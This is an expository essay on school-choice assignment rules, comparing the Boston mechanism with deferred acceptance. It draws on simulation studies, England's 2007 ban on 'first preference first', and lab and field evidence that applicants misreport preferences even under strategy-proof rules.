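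The typical New Haven family was willing to strategise but misunderstood the rule, so it was neither sincere nor sophisticated as Pathak and Sönmez define the terms. Using the beliefs that families stated in a survey, Kapor and colleagues estimated that a switch to DA would raise average welfare by as much as cutting 3.9 miles from each trip. That is 27 per cent of what the average family gained from having school choice rather than only its neighbourhood school or the option to leave the district. When they instead assumed that families' beliefs were accurate, they estimated that the switch would lower average welfare by the equivalent of 1.8 miles per trip.

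Engineering & Science University Magnet School was the favourite of 10.5 per cent of students in the survey but was listed first on 21.6 per cent of applications. The error arises when a researcher assumes that these families knew their chances of admission, and so must conclude that those who listed it first as a safe choice liked it enough to justify doing so. With the survey, researchers can recognise some of these choices as mistakes.

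Families answered the survey after learning their results and may have adjusted their memories, and only 72 per cent of applicants correctly recalled which school they had listed first. Kapor and colleagues got very similar results when they left out the families who remembered wrongly. The size of DA's gain is less certain. In a simpler model without the costs of taking part or the decision whether to accept a place, DA's advantage falls to 0.9 miles. DA still produces a loss in that model, of 0.2 miles, if the researchers assume accurate beliefs.

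In New Haven, about 40 per cent of families would gain from DA, 30 per cent would see no change, and about 30 per cent would lose. Some of the losers may be families that know their chances and now benefit from other people's mistakes.

### Who strategises well?

Boston's reformers had thought of sophistication as something some families have and others lack. In *Identifying the Harm of Manipulable School-Choice Mechanisms*, Dur, Hammond and Morrill (2018) looked for a direct measure of sophistication in Wake County, North Carolina. The county's school district was the fifteenth largest in the United States and used the Boston mechanism (*uneven playing fields in school choice*, 2018).

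Dur and colleagues classified students by how often they visited the district's school-choice website, counting those who visited more than once as sophisticated and those who visited only once as sincere. They estimated that sophisticated students had an advantage of 9.6 percentage points in the assignment. Since popular schools have a fixed number of seats, such an advantage probably comes partly at other students' expense.

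However, families may return to the website because they are anxious, well organised or still undecided about schools, and such families might have done better under any rule. The comparison also covers only the Boston mechanism, so it measures the gap between more and less sophisticated students under that mechanism, not whether the less sophisticated would get better schools under DA. In Cambridge, sincere students did worse than sophisticated ones under Boston, but they would still have lost slightly from a switch to DA.

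*Cognitive ability and games of school choice* (Basteck and Mantovani, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment that compared similar groups of participants under Boston and DA to test whether cognitive ability affects how they fare. Under Boston, participants of lower ability earned less and were over-represented at the worst school. Under DA, the earnings gap was smaller and student ability differed less across schools. This is good evidence that a strategy-proof rule narrows the gap between more and less able players. However, average earnings were lower under DA.

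Laboratory participants are usually university students, who may not behave like parents choosing schools. Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026) found that parents and students misreport their preferences at similar rates in the laboratory, which partly eases this concern. A larger problem is that experimenters tell participants what each school is worth to them, whereas real parents must work this out themselves.

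These results do not show that poor families strategise worse than rich ones. In New Haven, 3.4 per cent of poorer families and 3.1 per cent of better-off ones answered both questions about the rule correctly, though the better-off group had only 55 members. In Beijing, He found no evidence that wealthier or more educated parents were better at strategising. In Cambridge, an estimated 38 per cent of paid-lunch students were sincere, compared with 32 per cent of the others. Poorer families in New Haven do seem to gain more from DA, by about 0.9 miles on average, but the range of plausible values just includes zero.

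### Would better information be enough?

If families strategise badly, a district could help them instead of changing the rule, as the leader of the West Zone Parents Group proposed in 2005. Basteck and Mantovani take this idea seriously in *Aiding Applicants* because Boston can sometimes be better for everyone than any strategy-proof rule. They again found a large gap under Boston between participants of higher and lower ability, which such help would aim to reduce.

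Kapor and colleagues calculated that if every family in New Haven knew its chances exactly and chose the best list, average welfare under the existing Boston rule would rise by 4.5 miles, compared with 3.9 under DA. Correcting only families' misunderstanding of the effect of rank would raise it by about 1.7 miles. In their simulations, Boston matched DA only when families made almost no errors.

The district's existing efforts did not come close to that. Almost nine in ten families had used official sources, such as the school catalogue, a choice fair or a counsellor, but they were hardly better informed about their chances than families who had not.

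In Amsterdam, De Haan and colleagues found that a switch to DA would achieve over 90 per cent of the gain that students could get from playing Boston perfectly. The figure for New Haven is 88 per cent. Families in both cities would get these gains without strategising, provided that they ranked schools truthfully. If half of New Haven's families kept submitting their old lists, the gain from DA with four-school lists would fall from 3.5 miles to 1.9.

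### Why the signs differ

The table shows the average effect of a switch from the city's Boston-type rule to DA.

| City | Beliefs assumed | Sincere families | Sophisticated families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | Sophisticated families know their chances | Lose 0.024 miles | Lose 0.094 miles |
| Beijing, other parents as observed | Parents may make mistakes | Lose the equivalent of an 8% longer distance | Lose at least as much |
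| Beijing, other parents sincere or sophisticated | Sophisticated parents play best replies | Gain if under 80% of parents are sincere | Lose |
| Barcelona | Strategic families know their chances | Unclear; average over all families is a loss of €1,020 | Lose |
| Amsterdam | None needed to measure preferences | Not separated; average student gains | Would lose slightly if all played perfectly |
| New Haven | Families' own stated beliefs | Not separated; average family gains 3.9 miles | Would lose 0.55 miles if all knew their chances |

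The last column shows a consistent pattern. Families that strategize well under the Boston mechanism can lose from a switch to DA, which ignores how strongly they prefer one school to another. Studies that assume nearly all families strategize well, as in Barcelona and the main Cambridge estimate, therefore tend to find that the average family loses.

When researchers measure families' mistakes instead of ruling them out, the average family gains from a strategy-proof mechanism. Differences between cities cannot fully explain this, since Kapor and colleagues got the opposite result in New Haven when they changed only the assumption about beliefs. The Cambridge and Barcelona results might also shrink or reverse if researchers surveyed families there, although competition for places was mild in both cities, so mistakes may have done less harm.

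The Beijing and New Haven estimates cover different families, which may explain why Beijing looks like an exception. In Beijing, He allowed for mistakes and still found that sincere parents lose under DA, but that estimate follows a parent who tells the truth while others play too safe, so without DA she benefits from their mistakes. The New Haven average includes the people who make the mistakes. DA could therefore hurt sincere families in a city while helping those who strategise badly, whom Boston's planning team had also promised to protect.

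## What happened when England banned the manipulable rule?

The estimates from Cambridge, Beijing, Barcelona and New Haven come from simulations, but England provides evidence from an actual rule change. Its government banned the Boston mechanism in state schools for children starting in September 2008, and national records show which state school each child attended.

### "First preference first"

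Before the ban, an English school could order its applicants by "first preference first" or by "equal preference". Under first preference first, the school put every child whose parents ranked it first ahead of every child whose parents ranked it second, and so on, and used its official priorities only within each group. Equal preference, which ignores parents' rankings, is now compulsory, and Hampshire County Council's *How applications for school places are processed* tells parents that schools never learn where a family ranked them.

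Terrier, Pathak and Ren (2025), in *From Immediate Acceptance to Deferred Acceptance*, describe the procedure as DA run on whatever rankings of applicants the schools drew up. If every school in an area used equal preference, the result matched DA. If every school used first preference first, it matched Boston, because a child rejected by her first choice could never displace anyone who had ranked her next school higher than she had.

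Even one school that uses the first-preference-first criterion can make truthful ranking unsafe. In the small market, student 1 prefers school b, then school a, and DA assigns her to school a because she has higher priority there than student 3. If only school a adopts first preference first, student 3 keeps the seat because student 3 ranked school a first, and student 1 ends up at school c. Student 1 would have got into school a by ranking it first.

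The problem was worst near grammar schools, which select children by an entrance test, the 11-plus. In many areas, parents had to submit their lists before they knew the result. If they ranked a grammar school first and their child failed, the best nearby comprehensive (a school that does not select by ability) might already be full of children who had ranked it first. According to *Admission U-turn angers grammars*, an article in the teachers' magazine Tes, grammar school heads blamed the early deadline for a drop of around 15 per cent in admissions.

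Tes also reported, in *First choice ruling to be axed* (2005), that the officials who rule on objections to admission arrangements had ordered schools in Kent and Calderdale to drop the criterion, although the government's code of practice still approved it. The officials found that it forced parents to choose tactically. Six grammar schools in Kent used it, so a family that made a grammar school in neighbouring Bromley its first choice gave up its best chance of a place at one of the six.

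The government soon changed its position. In its 2006 consultation draft of the *School Admissions Code*, it listed "first preference first" among the criteria it called "clearly unfair", along with giving priority to children whose parents support the school financially. The draft would still have allowed "first preference first" in areas where all the schools agreed to it and none selected by ability or aptitude. The final Code, in force from February 2007, banned it everywhere.

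Graham Carter, who chaired a group of London admissions officials, made the argument about unsophisticated families most plainly. He said in 2006 that parents often could not identify the school most likely to offer them a place, and that "those who get it wrong or don't understand, lose out". The new Code also introduced a service to advise the parents who most needed help with their applications. England therefore adopted both a new rule and the kind of help that the leader of the West Zone Parents Group had proposed instead of a new rule.

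### How the study compares areas

In 2007, every school in 16 local authorities used first preference first, so those areas had the Boston mechanism. In 49 others, every school used equal preference. The ban forced the 16 to switch to DA and left the 49 as they were. Terrier and colleagues compared the two groups with difference-in-differences, a method that uses the areas that kept their rule to estimate how the others would have developed without the ban.

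They were mainly interested in the gap between poorer pupils, defined as those eligible for free school meals, and all other pupils, here called richer. The effect of the ban is the change in this gap in the 16 areas that switched minus the change in the other 49. For example, using invented numbers, if the gap in school quality grew from 10 points to 11 in the areas that switched and from 10 to 10.2 in the others, the method would attribute 0.8 points to the ban.

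The 16 areas were more rural than the 49, included no part of London and had fewer private schools. They also let parents list only three schools, while many of the 49 allowed six. The method can still work despite these differences, because it assumes only that the gap would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the ban. The gap had moved in parallel in the two groups in the years before, which makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it.

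The records do not show how families ranked schools, so Terrier and colleagues could not identify the sincere ones. They assumed that poorer families were less sophisticated on average. In an English survey from before the ban, mothers with a degree were three times as likely as mothers without qualifications to use formal sources on how schools chose between applicants and which schools were oversubscribed. But looking up information does not mean strategising well, and the studies of New Haven, Beijing and Cambridge did not show that poorer families strategise worse. Terrier and colleagues' study is therefore stronger evidence about poorer families than about unsophisticated ones.

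### Where poorer pupils went

The main measure of school quality is value-added, a school's estimated contribution to a pupil's chance of getting good grades in at least five GCSEs, the national exams at 16. The estimate accounts for how well the pupil was doing at 11. Terrier and colleagues fixed each school's value-added at its 2007 level, so any change comes from pupils attending different schools, not from schools getting better or worse.

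The table shows how outcomes changed for poorer pupils relative to richer ones. Competitive areas are the quarter of local authorities with the highest share of selective schools.

| Outcome | All 65 areas | 17 competitive areas |
|---|---|---|
| Value-added of the school attended | Down 0.8 points | Down 1.3 points |
| Schoolmates' test scores at 11 | Down 0.03 standard deviations | Down 0.071 standard deviations |
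| Share of schoolmates who are poor | Up 1.6 points | Up 3.1 points |
| Chance of attending a selective school | Down 1.1 points (not significant) | Down 2.5 points |
| Chance of reaching the target level in English and maths at 14 | Down 0.7 points (not significant) | Up 1.1 points (not significant) |

Before the ban, poorer pupils' schools had 10.4 points less value-added than richer pupils' schools, so the fall of 0.8 points widened the gap by about 8 per cent. These figures come from the January 2025 draft, and the value-added estimates are the same in an earlier version, Terrier, Pathak and Ren (2021). The published article, Terrier, Pathak and Ren (2026), also finds that the ban reduced school quality more for poorer pupils, mainly because fewer of them got into selective schools.

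The value-added result for all 65 areas is statistically weak. If the ban had no effect, chance alone would produce an estimate this far from zero more than one time in twenty. Compared with similar pupils in the 49 areas, richer pupils attended schools with 0.3 points more value-added after the ban and poorer pupils 0.5 points less, but neither change is clearly different from zero. In competitive areas, richer pupils gained 0.8 points and poorer pupils lost 0.5, so more of the widening gap came from richer pupils moving to better schools.

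The estimates for competitive areas are larger and statistically stronger, but only three of those 17 areas switched. A local event in one of the three could explain much of the result, and standard margins of error tend to be too narrow when so few areas change. The number of places at selective schools also fell by 1.7 per cent in the areas that switched and rose by 3.7 per cent in the others, so in the full sample even richer pupils became less likely to attend one. Terrier and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for the share of selective schools in each area.

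The new Code also advised selective schools to tell parents their child's test result before they applied elsewhere. This could have encouraged richer families in the 49 comparison areas to apply to grammar schools too, but Terrier and colleagues found that richer pupils' enrolment in selective schools there did not rise relative to poorer pupils'.

The switch to truthful ranking was probably incomplete. Because lists had room for only three schools, some families still had reason to include a safe one. Tes reported in *Code breakers get the message* that some admission authorities kept favouring first preferences in breach of the Code. Both facts suggest that a complete switch could have had larger effects. The measured effects also grew over time, perhaps because parents needed several years to adjust.

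### Two opposed effects

Terrier and colleagues expected the ban to affect sincere families in two opposite ways. Suppose an area has a grammar school and a popular comprehensive. A sophisticated family prefers the grammar school but isn't sure its child will do well enough in the test. Under the Boston mechanism, it ranks the comprehensive first to be safe, and a sincere family's child with a slightly lower score gets the grammar school place. After the ban, the sophisticated family can try for the grammar school without risking the comprehensive, and its child gets the place instead. They call this the competition-for-top-schools effect. Sincere students in the lottery examples benefited in the same way when sophisticated ones avoided the top school.

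The other effect, which they call trickle-down, is on lower choices: after the ban, a sincere family that misses the grammar school no longer loses its priority at the comprehensive it ranked second. Boston's reformers had wanted to protect families from this kind of loss.

Terrier and colleagues looked for this second kind of benefit and did not find it. After the ban, poorer pupils were no less likely to attend a school whose test scores were in the bottom quarter for their area. Only about 31 per cent of English schools were oversubscribed in 2006, so a sincere family that missed its first choice could often still get its second. The Boston mechanism probably caused little of this harm in England, so DA had little to prevent.

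If second choices often had room, richer families had a less obvious reason to avoid the top schools. Terrier and colleagues suggest that richer parents care more about exam results, so their second choices were popular too. Few parents admitted to strategising. In the survey before the ban, 5 per cent said they had not applied to a school they favoured, and another 5 per cent said they had not listed schools in their true order of preference. But selective schools took only 10.6 per cent of richer pupils and 5.8 per cent of poorer ones in 2007, so a small change in who applied could noticeably change who got in.

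If this explanation is right, DA did protect families who strategised badly, but in England many of them were better-off families who had been too cautious about grammar schools.

### A harder contest in China

The trickle-down effect should matter more where most places fill up. Chen, Jiang and Kesten (2020) and Song, Tomoeda and Xia (2020) study China's switch from the Boston mechanism to variants of DA in college admissions. According to Terrier and colleagues, the first paper describes ten million students competing for seven million places. Under the old rule, 74 per cent of them got their stated first choice, compared with 93 per cent in the English areas that used Boston.

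The switch reduced the share of students who got their stated first choice by 24 percentage points in China and by 8 in England's competitive areas. It made little difference in England's other areas. This supports the view that the choice of rule matters more when competition is stiffer. Because these are stated first choices, the declines do not show that students were worse off.

Song, Tomoeda and Xia found that more than a tenth of students in China had applied cautiously under the old rule, much like the English families who avoided grammar schools. Because three million students were bound to miss out, a sincere applicant who missed her first choice faced more risk than her English counterpart, so DA should protect her more. But Chinese universities admit students by exam score, so DA also exposes her to competition from high scorers who used to apply cautiously. Terrier and colleagues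 say the Chinese studies did not focus on comparing richer and poorer pupils, so we still need evidence on which effect was larger for poor applicants in China.

### Schools that had chosen the criterion themselves

In many English local authorities, some schools used first preference first and others did not. About 35 per cent of schools, including many church schools, could set their own admission criteria, and 32 per cent of those schools used first preference first in 2007. In competitive areas, schools that set their own criteria were 16.6 percentage points more likely to use it if the nearest school was selective. Carter said that the criterion could deter parents from applying to selective schools, and a witness in the House of Commons called it "sort of blackmailing parents".

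Terrier and colleagues compared the non-selective schools that had chosen the criterion with equal-preference schools in areas where no school had used it. They left other schools in the same area out of the comparison because a child who leaves one school usually goes to another nearby, so the ban would have affected those schools too.

After the ban, the share of poorer pupils at the schools that had to drop the criterion rose by 3.9 percentage points relative to the comparison schools. The share of pupils who had scored in the top tenth nationally at age 11 fell by 1.5 points, and the share from the bottom tenth rose by 1.4. At the two schools nearest to each of these schools, the share of poorer pupils fell by 3.5 points.

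Terrier and colleagues conclude that richer families stopped ranking these schools first as insurance and applied to better schools nearby, where their children displaced poorer ones. But poorer families may already have wanted the schools with the criterion. A family that ranked such a school second used to lose its priority there and might end up at the school next door, but after the ban it could get in. This would also produce a rise in poorer pupils at that school and a fall at its neighbours. The schools that had used the criterion took pupils with slightly above-average scores, so some of the newcomers may well have been pleased. We would need the parents' lists to tell how many children the ban displaced and how many it helped.

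### Better schools or preferred schools?

The main results have the same difficulty, because the sixth premise of the argument for protection concerns families' own preferences, but the English study measures the quality of the schools that children attended. Parents usually like schools with high-scoring pupils, but poorer parents tend to give less weight to a school's performance, and some may prefer a school close to home or where their child has friends. Terrier and colleagues themselves warn against treating changes in schoolmates as changes in welfare.

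The ban also did not measurably widen the gap in pupils' own achievement three years after they started secondary school. Across all 65 areas, the margin of error is about 1.6 points either way, which makes a large effect unlikely. In the competitive areas it is about four points, so the ban could have widened or narrowed the gap there without the study detecting it. Terrier and colleagues found that poorer pupils benefit less than richer ones from attending a school with high value-added, especially where value-added is highest. Losing places at those schools may therefore have harmed them less than the value-added figures suggest.

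The results also depend on how popular schools choose among applicants. Once richer families applied freely to grammar schools, test scores decided who got in, and richer children tend to score higher. If a lottery had decided instead, the extra applicants would have reduced rich and poor applicants' chances equally. Terrier and colleagues found no effect of the ban in the less competitive areas, where hardly any school selects by test. They suggest that authorities that want more poor pupils in top schools may also need to drop the tests or reserve places for disadvantaged children.

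## Does strategy-proofness protect people who do not recognise it?

The fifth premise of the argument for protection is that families recognise that it is safe to rank schools truthfully, or at least do so. Much of the benefit can depend on this. In New Haven, the estimated gain from DA fell by almost half when the researchers assumed that half the families kept submitting their old lists.

Chen and Sönmez tested the premise in a laboratory experiment published in 2006. Participants earned a different sum of money at each school, so the experimenters knew everyone's true ranking. About 30 per cent of participants submitted a false ranking under DA, and more did so under TTC, according to Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*. About 80 per cent did so under Boston, so the change of rule clearly affected behaviour, but a large minority still tried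 to gain from a false ranking under DA, where that is impossible. Meisner and von Wangenheim (2022), in *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms*, write that Chen and Sönmez noticed participants moving a safe school in their own district up the list and schools with few seats down.

Dozens of later experiments produced similar results, but people might do better outside the laboratory. Participants play for small sums, have only minutes to absorb the rules and cannot ask anyone for advice. Experimenters also avoid telling participants that it is best to report their true preferences, because participants might then do so only because they were told to. Hassidim and his colleagues studied a real admissions system where none of these conditions applied.

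### Applicants who turned down a scholarship

Researchers usually can't tell whether a real applicant's list is false, because they don't know what she wants. But some admissions systems ask applicants to rank the same course twice, once with funding and once without. Hardly anyone would rather pay for a place than have it free, so an applicant who ranks the unfunded place higher, or lists it alone, has almost certainly misreported.

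Israel's graduate programmes in psychology switched to a version of DA in 2014. Two of the three economists had proposed the system and took care to explain it. Every email and letter to applicants advised them to rank truthfully, and lists could be as long as they liked. Applicants saw a warning if they ranked a programme with a scholarship but not without one, or the reverse. The scholarships were prestigious and had no conditions attached.

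Hassidim and colleagues found 704 lists over two years that included an unfunded place in a programme that also offered funded ones. In 137 of these (19.5 per cent), applicants ranked the unfunded place above the funded one or left the funded one out. Applicants whom no programme would admit were more than twice as likely to do this as other applicants. Applicants who did well in the entrance exam were less likely to do it. The link with family wealth was weak and statistically uncertain.

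Few of them lost anything. Counting only the latest list of anyone who applied twice, 130 applicants had made the error, and between 3 and 10 of them missed a scholarship as a result. The lower figure assumes that the funded place belonged just above the unfunded one on the list, and the higher figure assumes that it belonged at the very top. The economists could detect only this one kind of false ranking, so other mistakes may have cost applicants more. Asking people is no substitute for such records. When interviewers telephoned applicants in 2015, only 29 of the 53 respondents who had made the error said so. (The study appeared in 2021 as *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures*.)

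Mistakes cost more in Hungary, where about 100,000 people a year apply to college through a version of DA. Shorrer and Sóvágó (2023), in *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, found that 11 per cent of applicants gave up a free chance of a tuition waiver. Between 12.3 and 18.7 per cent of these choices affected the outcome, at an average cost of $6,600, so roughly 1.4 to 2.1 per cent of all applicants lost money. The Hungarian rule is not fully strategy-proof, because applicants pay a fee for each programme after the third, but asking for the waiver as well adds no fee.

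An earlier draft, *Obvious Mistakes in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment* (Shorrer and Sóvágó, 2018), shows that these mistakes were more common among applicants with weaker school records and, other things equal, among richer applicants.

In the Australian state of Victoria, applicants could apply for the same course at full price or with a subsidy that covered about half the tuition. Of 2,915 applicants who listed a full-price course and had space left on their list, 1,009 left out the subsidised version of at least one such course. Artemov, Che and He (2017), in *Strategic ‘Mistakes’*, calculated that between 14 and 201 of them would have got a better place by including it. Weaker students left it out more often, but omissions that led to a worse place were no more common among them.

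| Applicants | Share who made the mistake | More common among | Mistakes that cost something | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, graduate psychology | 19.5% of lists where it was visible | Applicants no programme wanted | 2–8% | A scholarship, at least $2,050 a year |
| Hungary, college | 11% of applicants | Richer and lower-achieving applicants | 12–19% | $6,600 on average |
| Victoria, college | 35% of those who listed a full-price course | Lower-achieving applicants | 1–20% | About half the tuition |

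American medical students use a version of DA to find their first hospital posts, and they receive substantial training in how it works. Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, recruited 1,714 of them just after they had submitted their real lists. The students applied to five imaginary hospitals, each worth a gift card of a different value. Everyone had some chance at every hospital, so any false list lowered a student's expected payment. Even so, 23 per cent submitted one. Students who did badly on reasoning puzzles were more likely to submit a false list, as were students whom the experimenters had randomly given a low test score in the exercise.

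These students seem to bring similar habits to the real match. In a survey by Rees-Jones, 17 per cent of 579 students said that the list they had submitted was not their true order, though only 5 per cent gave a strategic reason. Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues (2020), in *Misunderstanding the Match*, asked 140 third-year students at one medical school what would influence their lists. Of these, 63 per cent said that how competitive they thought they were would matter at least moderately, when it should not matter at all.

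All these people were applying to university or already had a degree. Parents choosing a school are less educated on average, and in laboratory experiments they misreport their preferences about as often as students do.

### Mistakes that cost little, and mistakes that help others

In all three countries, most of the mistakes did not change the applicant's place, because they involved courses she would not have got into anyway. If an applicant with a score of 70 leaves out her favourite course, which has never admitted anyone below 95, her list misstates her preferences, but she gets the same place as if she had included it.

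Artemov, Che and He (2022), in *Stable Matching with Mistaken Agents*, turned this into a theorem about large markets. They assume that applicants know their own scores and may make any mistake whose harm to them shrinks towards zero as the market grows. Then, even if nearly everyone submits a false list, almost all applicants will get the best place that would have accepted them, and the assignment will be close to the one DA produces from true rankings.

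This is reassuring about DA as a whole, but less so about school choice. Some Hungarian applicants lost thousands of dollars, so their mistakes were not the harmless kind the theorem describes. In many cities, a lottery decides between children after families have submitted their lists. Almost any child then has a real chance at a popular school, so leaving it off the list is never close to harmless. The theorem covers neither that case nor the Boston mechanism.

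When a mistake does cost an applicant a place, someone else gets that place. In Hungary, the students who received the tuition waivers that others missed came from poorer families, on average, than the students who had failed to apply for them. The mistakes also increased the number of people who went to college, because many poorer students apply only for funded places. Teaching everyone to rank correctly would have taken some of those waivers away from poorer students.

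Artemov and colleagues also give an example, adapted from Roth, in which an applicant's false list helps others and does not hurt her. She lists only her last choice, and two other applicants get their first choices. If she had listed her true preferences, she would have displaced one of them, who would have displaced the other, who would have displaced her. She would have ended up with the same assignment, and the other two would have dropped to their second choices.

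### Misunderstanding and pessimism

People who understand how DA works may still submit false lists, because they can fail to see that a false list will not help them. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024), in *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, taught one group to run DA by hand on a screen. Three quarters of the group could then work out their own assignment correctly at the first attempt. But on questions about whether a false list could help them, the group scored 56 per cent, against 54 per cent for people who had learned almost nothing about the rule. This fits the mathematics, since strategy-proofness is not apparent from the usual description of DA and takes some work to prove.

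Others had been told that the mechanism was strategy-proof but didn't believe it. In a survey after the 2014 match in Israel, 18 per cent of respondents said there was a strategic advantage in ranking programmes where they had a better chance, although the question included a reminder that there was none. Most of that 18 per cent could not explain the advantage.

The same person may tell the truth on some occasions and not on others, which misunderstanding alone does not explain. In an experiment by the economist Shengwu Li, four participants ranked four cash prizes, and a computer assigned the prizes in order of a random priority score between 1 and 10, which each participant knew before ranking. Participants with the lowest score told the truth 61 per cent of the time, and those with the highest 91 per cent. Hassidim and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared each participant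 only with herself, so differences in ability cannot account for it. A false list cost 21 cents on average, when participants were earning about 64 cents a round.

Similarly, when the Hungarian government cut the number of tuition waivers in business, law and the social sciences in 2012, applicants in those fields became much more likely not to ask for one. A later paper on the same data, *Dominated choices under deferred acceptance mechanism*, confirms that people make more of these mistakes when waivers are harder to get. Many applicants seem to decide that they have no chance and so do not ask. This hurts only those who were too pessimistic and would have received a waiver.

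### Avoiding disappointment

Meisner and von Wangenheim offer an explanation in which the student fully understands the rule but is loss-averse. Falling short of her expectations hurts her more than exceeding them by the same amount pleases her.

Suppose a student is certain of a place at her district school, which is worth 60 to her, and has a 20 per cent chance at an elite school worth 100. If she ranks the elite school first, her place is worth 68 on average. But she also compares the school she gets with the one she might have got, and a loss counts three times as much as a gain.

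- With probability 0.8 she goes to the district school. She had a 20 per cent chance of something worth 40 more, so her disappointment is 0.2 × 40 × 3 = 24.
- With probability 0.2 she gets into the elite school. She had expected to miss it with probability 0.8, so her pleasure is 0.8 × 40 = 32.

On average, these feelings lower the value of the truthful list by 0.8 × 24 − 0.2 × 32 = 12.8, to 55.2. If she leaves the elite school out, she gets 60 and feels no disappointment.

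In the model, the student's choice depends on the weight on losses minus the weight on gains, which Meisner and von Wangenheim call Λ and which is 2 in this example. When she is certain of a place at one school, as here, she gives up on the better one if her chance there is below 1 − 1/Λ, or one half. If losses counted only twice as much as gains, Λ would be 1 and she would always rank the schools truthfully. A survey of more than 600 estimates that they cite puts the average weight on losses close to 2, with about 38 per cent of the estimates above it, so the model describes only some people.

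The model also predicts that a student with these feelings may demote her favourite school, but that if she ranks it first she has no reason to misorder the rest. Of the 24 ways to order four prizes, only 8 fit the model, including the true order. In Li's data, 71 per cent of lists were true and 87.5 per cent fitted the model. So about 57 per cent of the false lists fitted, compared with the 30 per cent expected if people had picked false lists at random. This is decent support for the model, but many false lists must have another cause.

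For a strongly loss-averse student, DA is not really strategy-proof, and explaining the rule will not persuade her to apply to the elite school. Her seat may go to a bolder or more confident student with lower priority. Meisner and von Wangenheim conclude that DA does not level the playing field between such students.

### Misplaced confidence

In *Beyond Strategy-Proofness*, Meisner and fellow economists Müge Süer, Michel Tolksdorf and Sokol Tominaj have since tested the effect of confidence. According to 190researchblog, they gave participants either a hard or an easy test, then let a computer assign them to schools in order of their scores. People who find a test hard tend to assume that they did worse than others, although everyone else found it hard too. Among participants who did not know their rank, this underconfidence led to significantly more justified envy than overconfidence did,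 because better-placed students had not asked for schools they could have had.

The experimenters then told participants how they ranked. Top scorers who had been underconfident did better. But justified envy rose among those below the top who had taken the easy test, because optimism about their rank had kept many of them reporting their true preferences, and they stopped when they learned how low they ranked.

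Overconfidence can be harmful. In Rees-Jones and Skowronek's experiment, it was one of the traits associated with submitting false lists. They measured it by asking students how well they thought they had done on reasoning puzzles compared with others, which may have picked out students who thought they could beat the system.

### Could the authority depart from the rule unnoticed?

A family may also accept that truthful ranking is safe under DA but doubt that the authority is using DA. Only three of the applicants interviewed in Israel blamed misunderstanding or mistrust of the system for their mistake, so distrust was probably a minor cause there. Families elsewhere have had better reason for distrust. In Washington, D.C., in 2015, officials let seven politically connected families bypass the school lottery. In Gothenburg in 2020, a new computer system measured distances wrongly and placed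 nearly 450 children in the wrong schools.

In *Credibility in School Choice* (August 2026), Sirguiado and Xie ask which rules would let an authority favour somebody without detection. They assume that each family knows the rule, everyone's priorities and its own list, but not other families' lists. The authority can make an assignment other than the one the rule prescribes and go undetected if each family's observations are consistent with the rule under some possible lists from the others. A rule is credible if the authority can never benefit anyone in this way.

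The small market from the first section shows the difference between Boston and DA. Suppose the city announces Boston and all three students rank the schools truthfully. Boston would give student 1 her last choice, c, but an official who wants to help her uses the DA assignment instead, which gives her a. Student 3 then loses a to student 1, and student 2 loses b to student 3. Each loser sees that the student who got the seat has higher priority at that school and may have ranked it first, so even if the city publishes every child's school, nobody can prove that anything is wrong.

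Suppose instead that the city announces DA, but the official lets students 1 and 3 swap schools so that both get their first choice. If the city publishes the full assignment, student 2 sees that student 1 got into b, where student 2 has higher priority, and knows that DA could not have produced this. If each family learns only its own result, student 2 sees only that she got her second choice and does not notice the swap.

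Sirguiado and Xie prove that DA is strictly more credible than Boston, however much of the assignment families see. If everyone sees all of it, DA is the only stable rule that is credible. DA is also more credible than TTC when families see the whole assignment, but less credible when they see only their own places, which is closer to what happens in practice. The same is true of DA compared with efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance (EADA), a variant of DA that ignores a priority when it keeps others out of a seat without helping its holder. If families cannot check each other's lottery numbers, DA is no longer more credible than TTC or EADA, even when the city publishes everything.

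These theorems concern what an official could hide. Researchers have yet to test whether parents who can check the result are more willing to rank schools truthfully. To find out, a city would have to publish where each child went to school, and many parents would object.

### Making the truth obvious

One remedy is to change the procedure so that people can easily see that telling the truth is safe. Li (2017) called this stricter standard obvious strategy-proofness. Under an obviously strategy-proof rule, at the first point where a given lie would require a student to act differently, the worst result she could still get by being truthful is at least as good as the best she could get by lying.

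DA fails this test. Student 1 in the small market wants b, then a, then c. Before she knows the other lists, she can see that ranking truthfully might get her c and that ranking a first might get her a. Whenever the lie would get her a, the truth would get her a or b, but she has to work through the rules case by case to see this. If students instead choose in a fixed order from the seats that are left, each can simply take her favourite. Li found that most mistakes disappeared when participants chose in turn.

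A city could use that procedure if it ranks all its children by one exam, but generally not if priorities differ from school to school. Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski proved that no series of questions, in any order, can be obviously strategy-proof and always reach DA's assignment. A case with three schools of one seat each shows why. Suppose, to make the officials' task as easy as possible, that they know in advance that each student has one of only two rankings.

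| Student | Possible true rankings | School | Priority order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | v, u, w or w, v, u | u | 13, 14, 15 |
| 14 | w, v, u or u, w, v | v | 14, 15, 13 |
| 15 | u, w, v or v, u, w | w | 15, 13, 14 |

Some student has to answer first. Suppose it is student 13, whose true ranking is v, u, w. If she reports it truthfully, she may end up at u, because student 15 may also want v most and has higher priority there. If she claims to want w most, she may end up at v. This happens if students 14 and 15 both want u. Student 15 loses u to student 14, moves on to w and displaces student 13, who then finds v empty. The best result of lying is therefore better than the worst result of telling the truth. The table is symmetric across students, so the same problem arises if the officials start with student 14 or 15. Since the officials cannot avoid this problem even when each student has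 only two possible rankings, they cannot avoid it in general.

Rees-Jones and Skowronek conclude that no stable rule is obviously strategy-proof in general, so a city that insists on stability has to rely on some sophistication among families. Even the simpler procedure left some justified envy in the experiment on confidence, although participants who chose in sequence and could see the remaining seats produced less of it than participants who knew only their rank.

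### Describing the rule differently

A district can also keep DA and change the explanation. In a menu description, the district first explains how other people's lists determine a student's menu, which is the set of schools she could get by submitting some list. It then tells her that she will get whichever school on the menu she ranked highest. This order should let her see why it is safe to rank schools truthfully.

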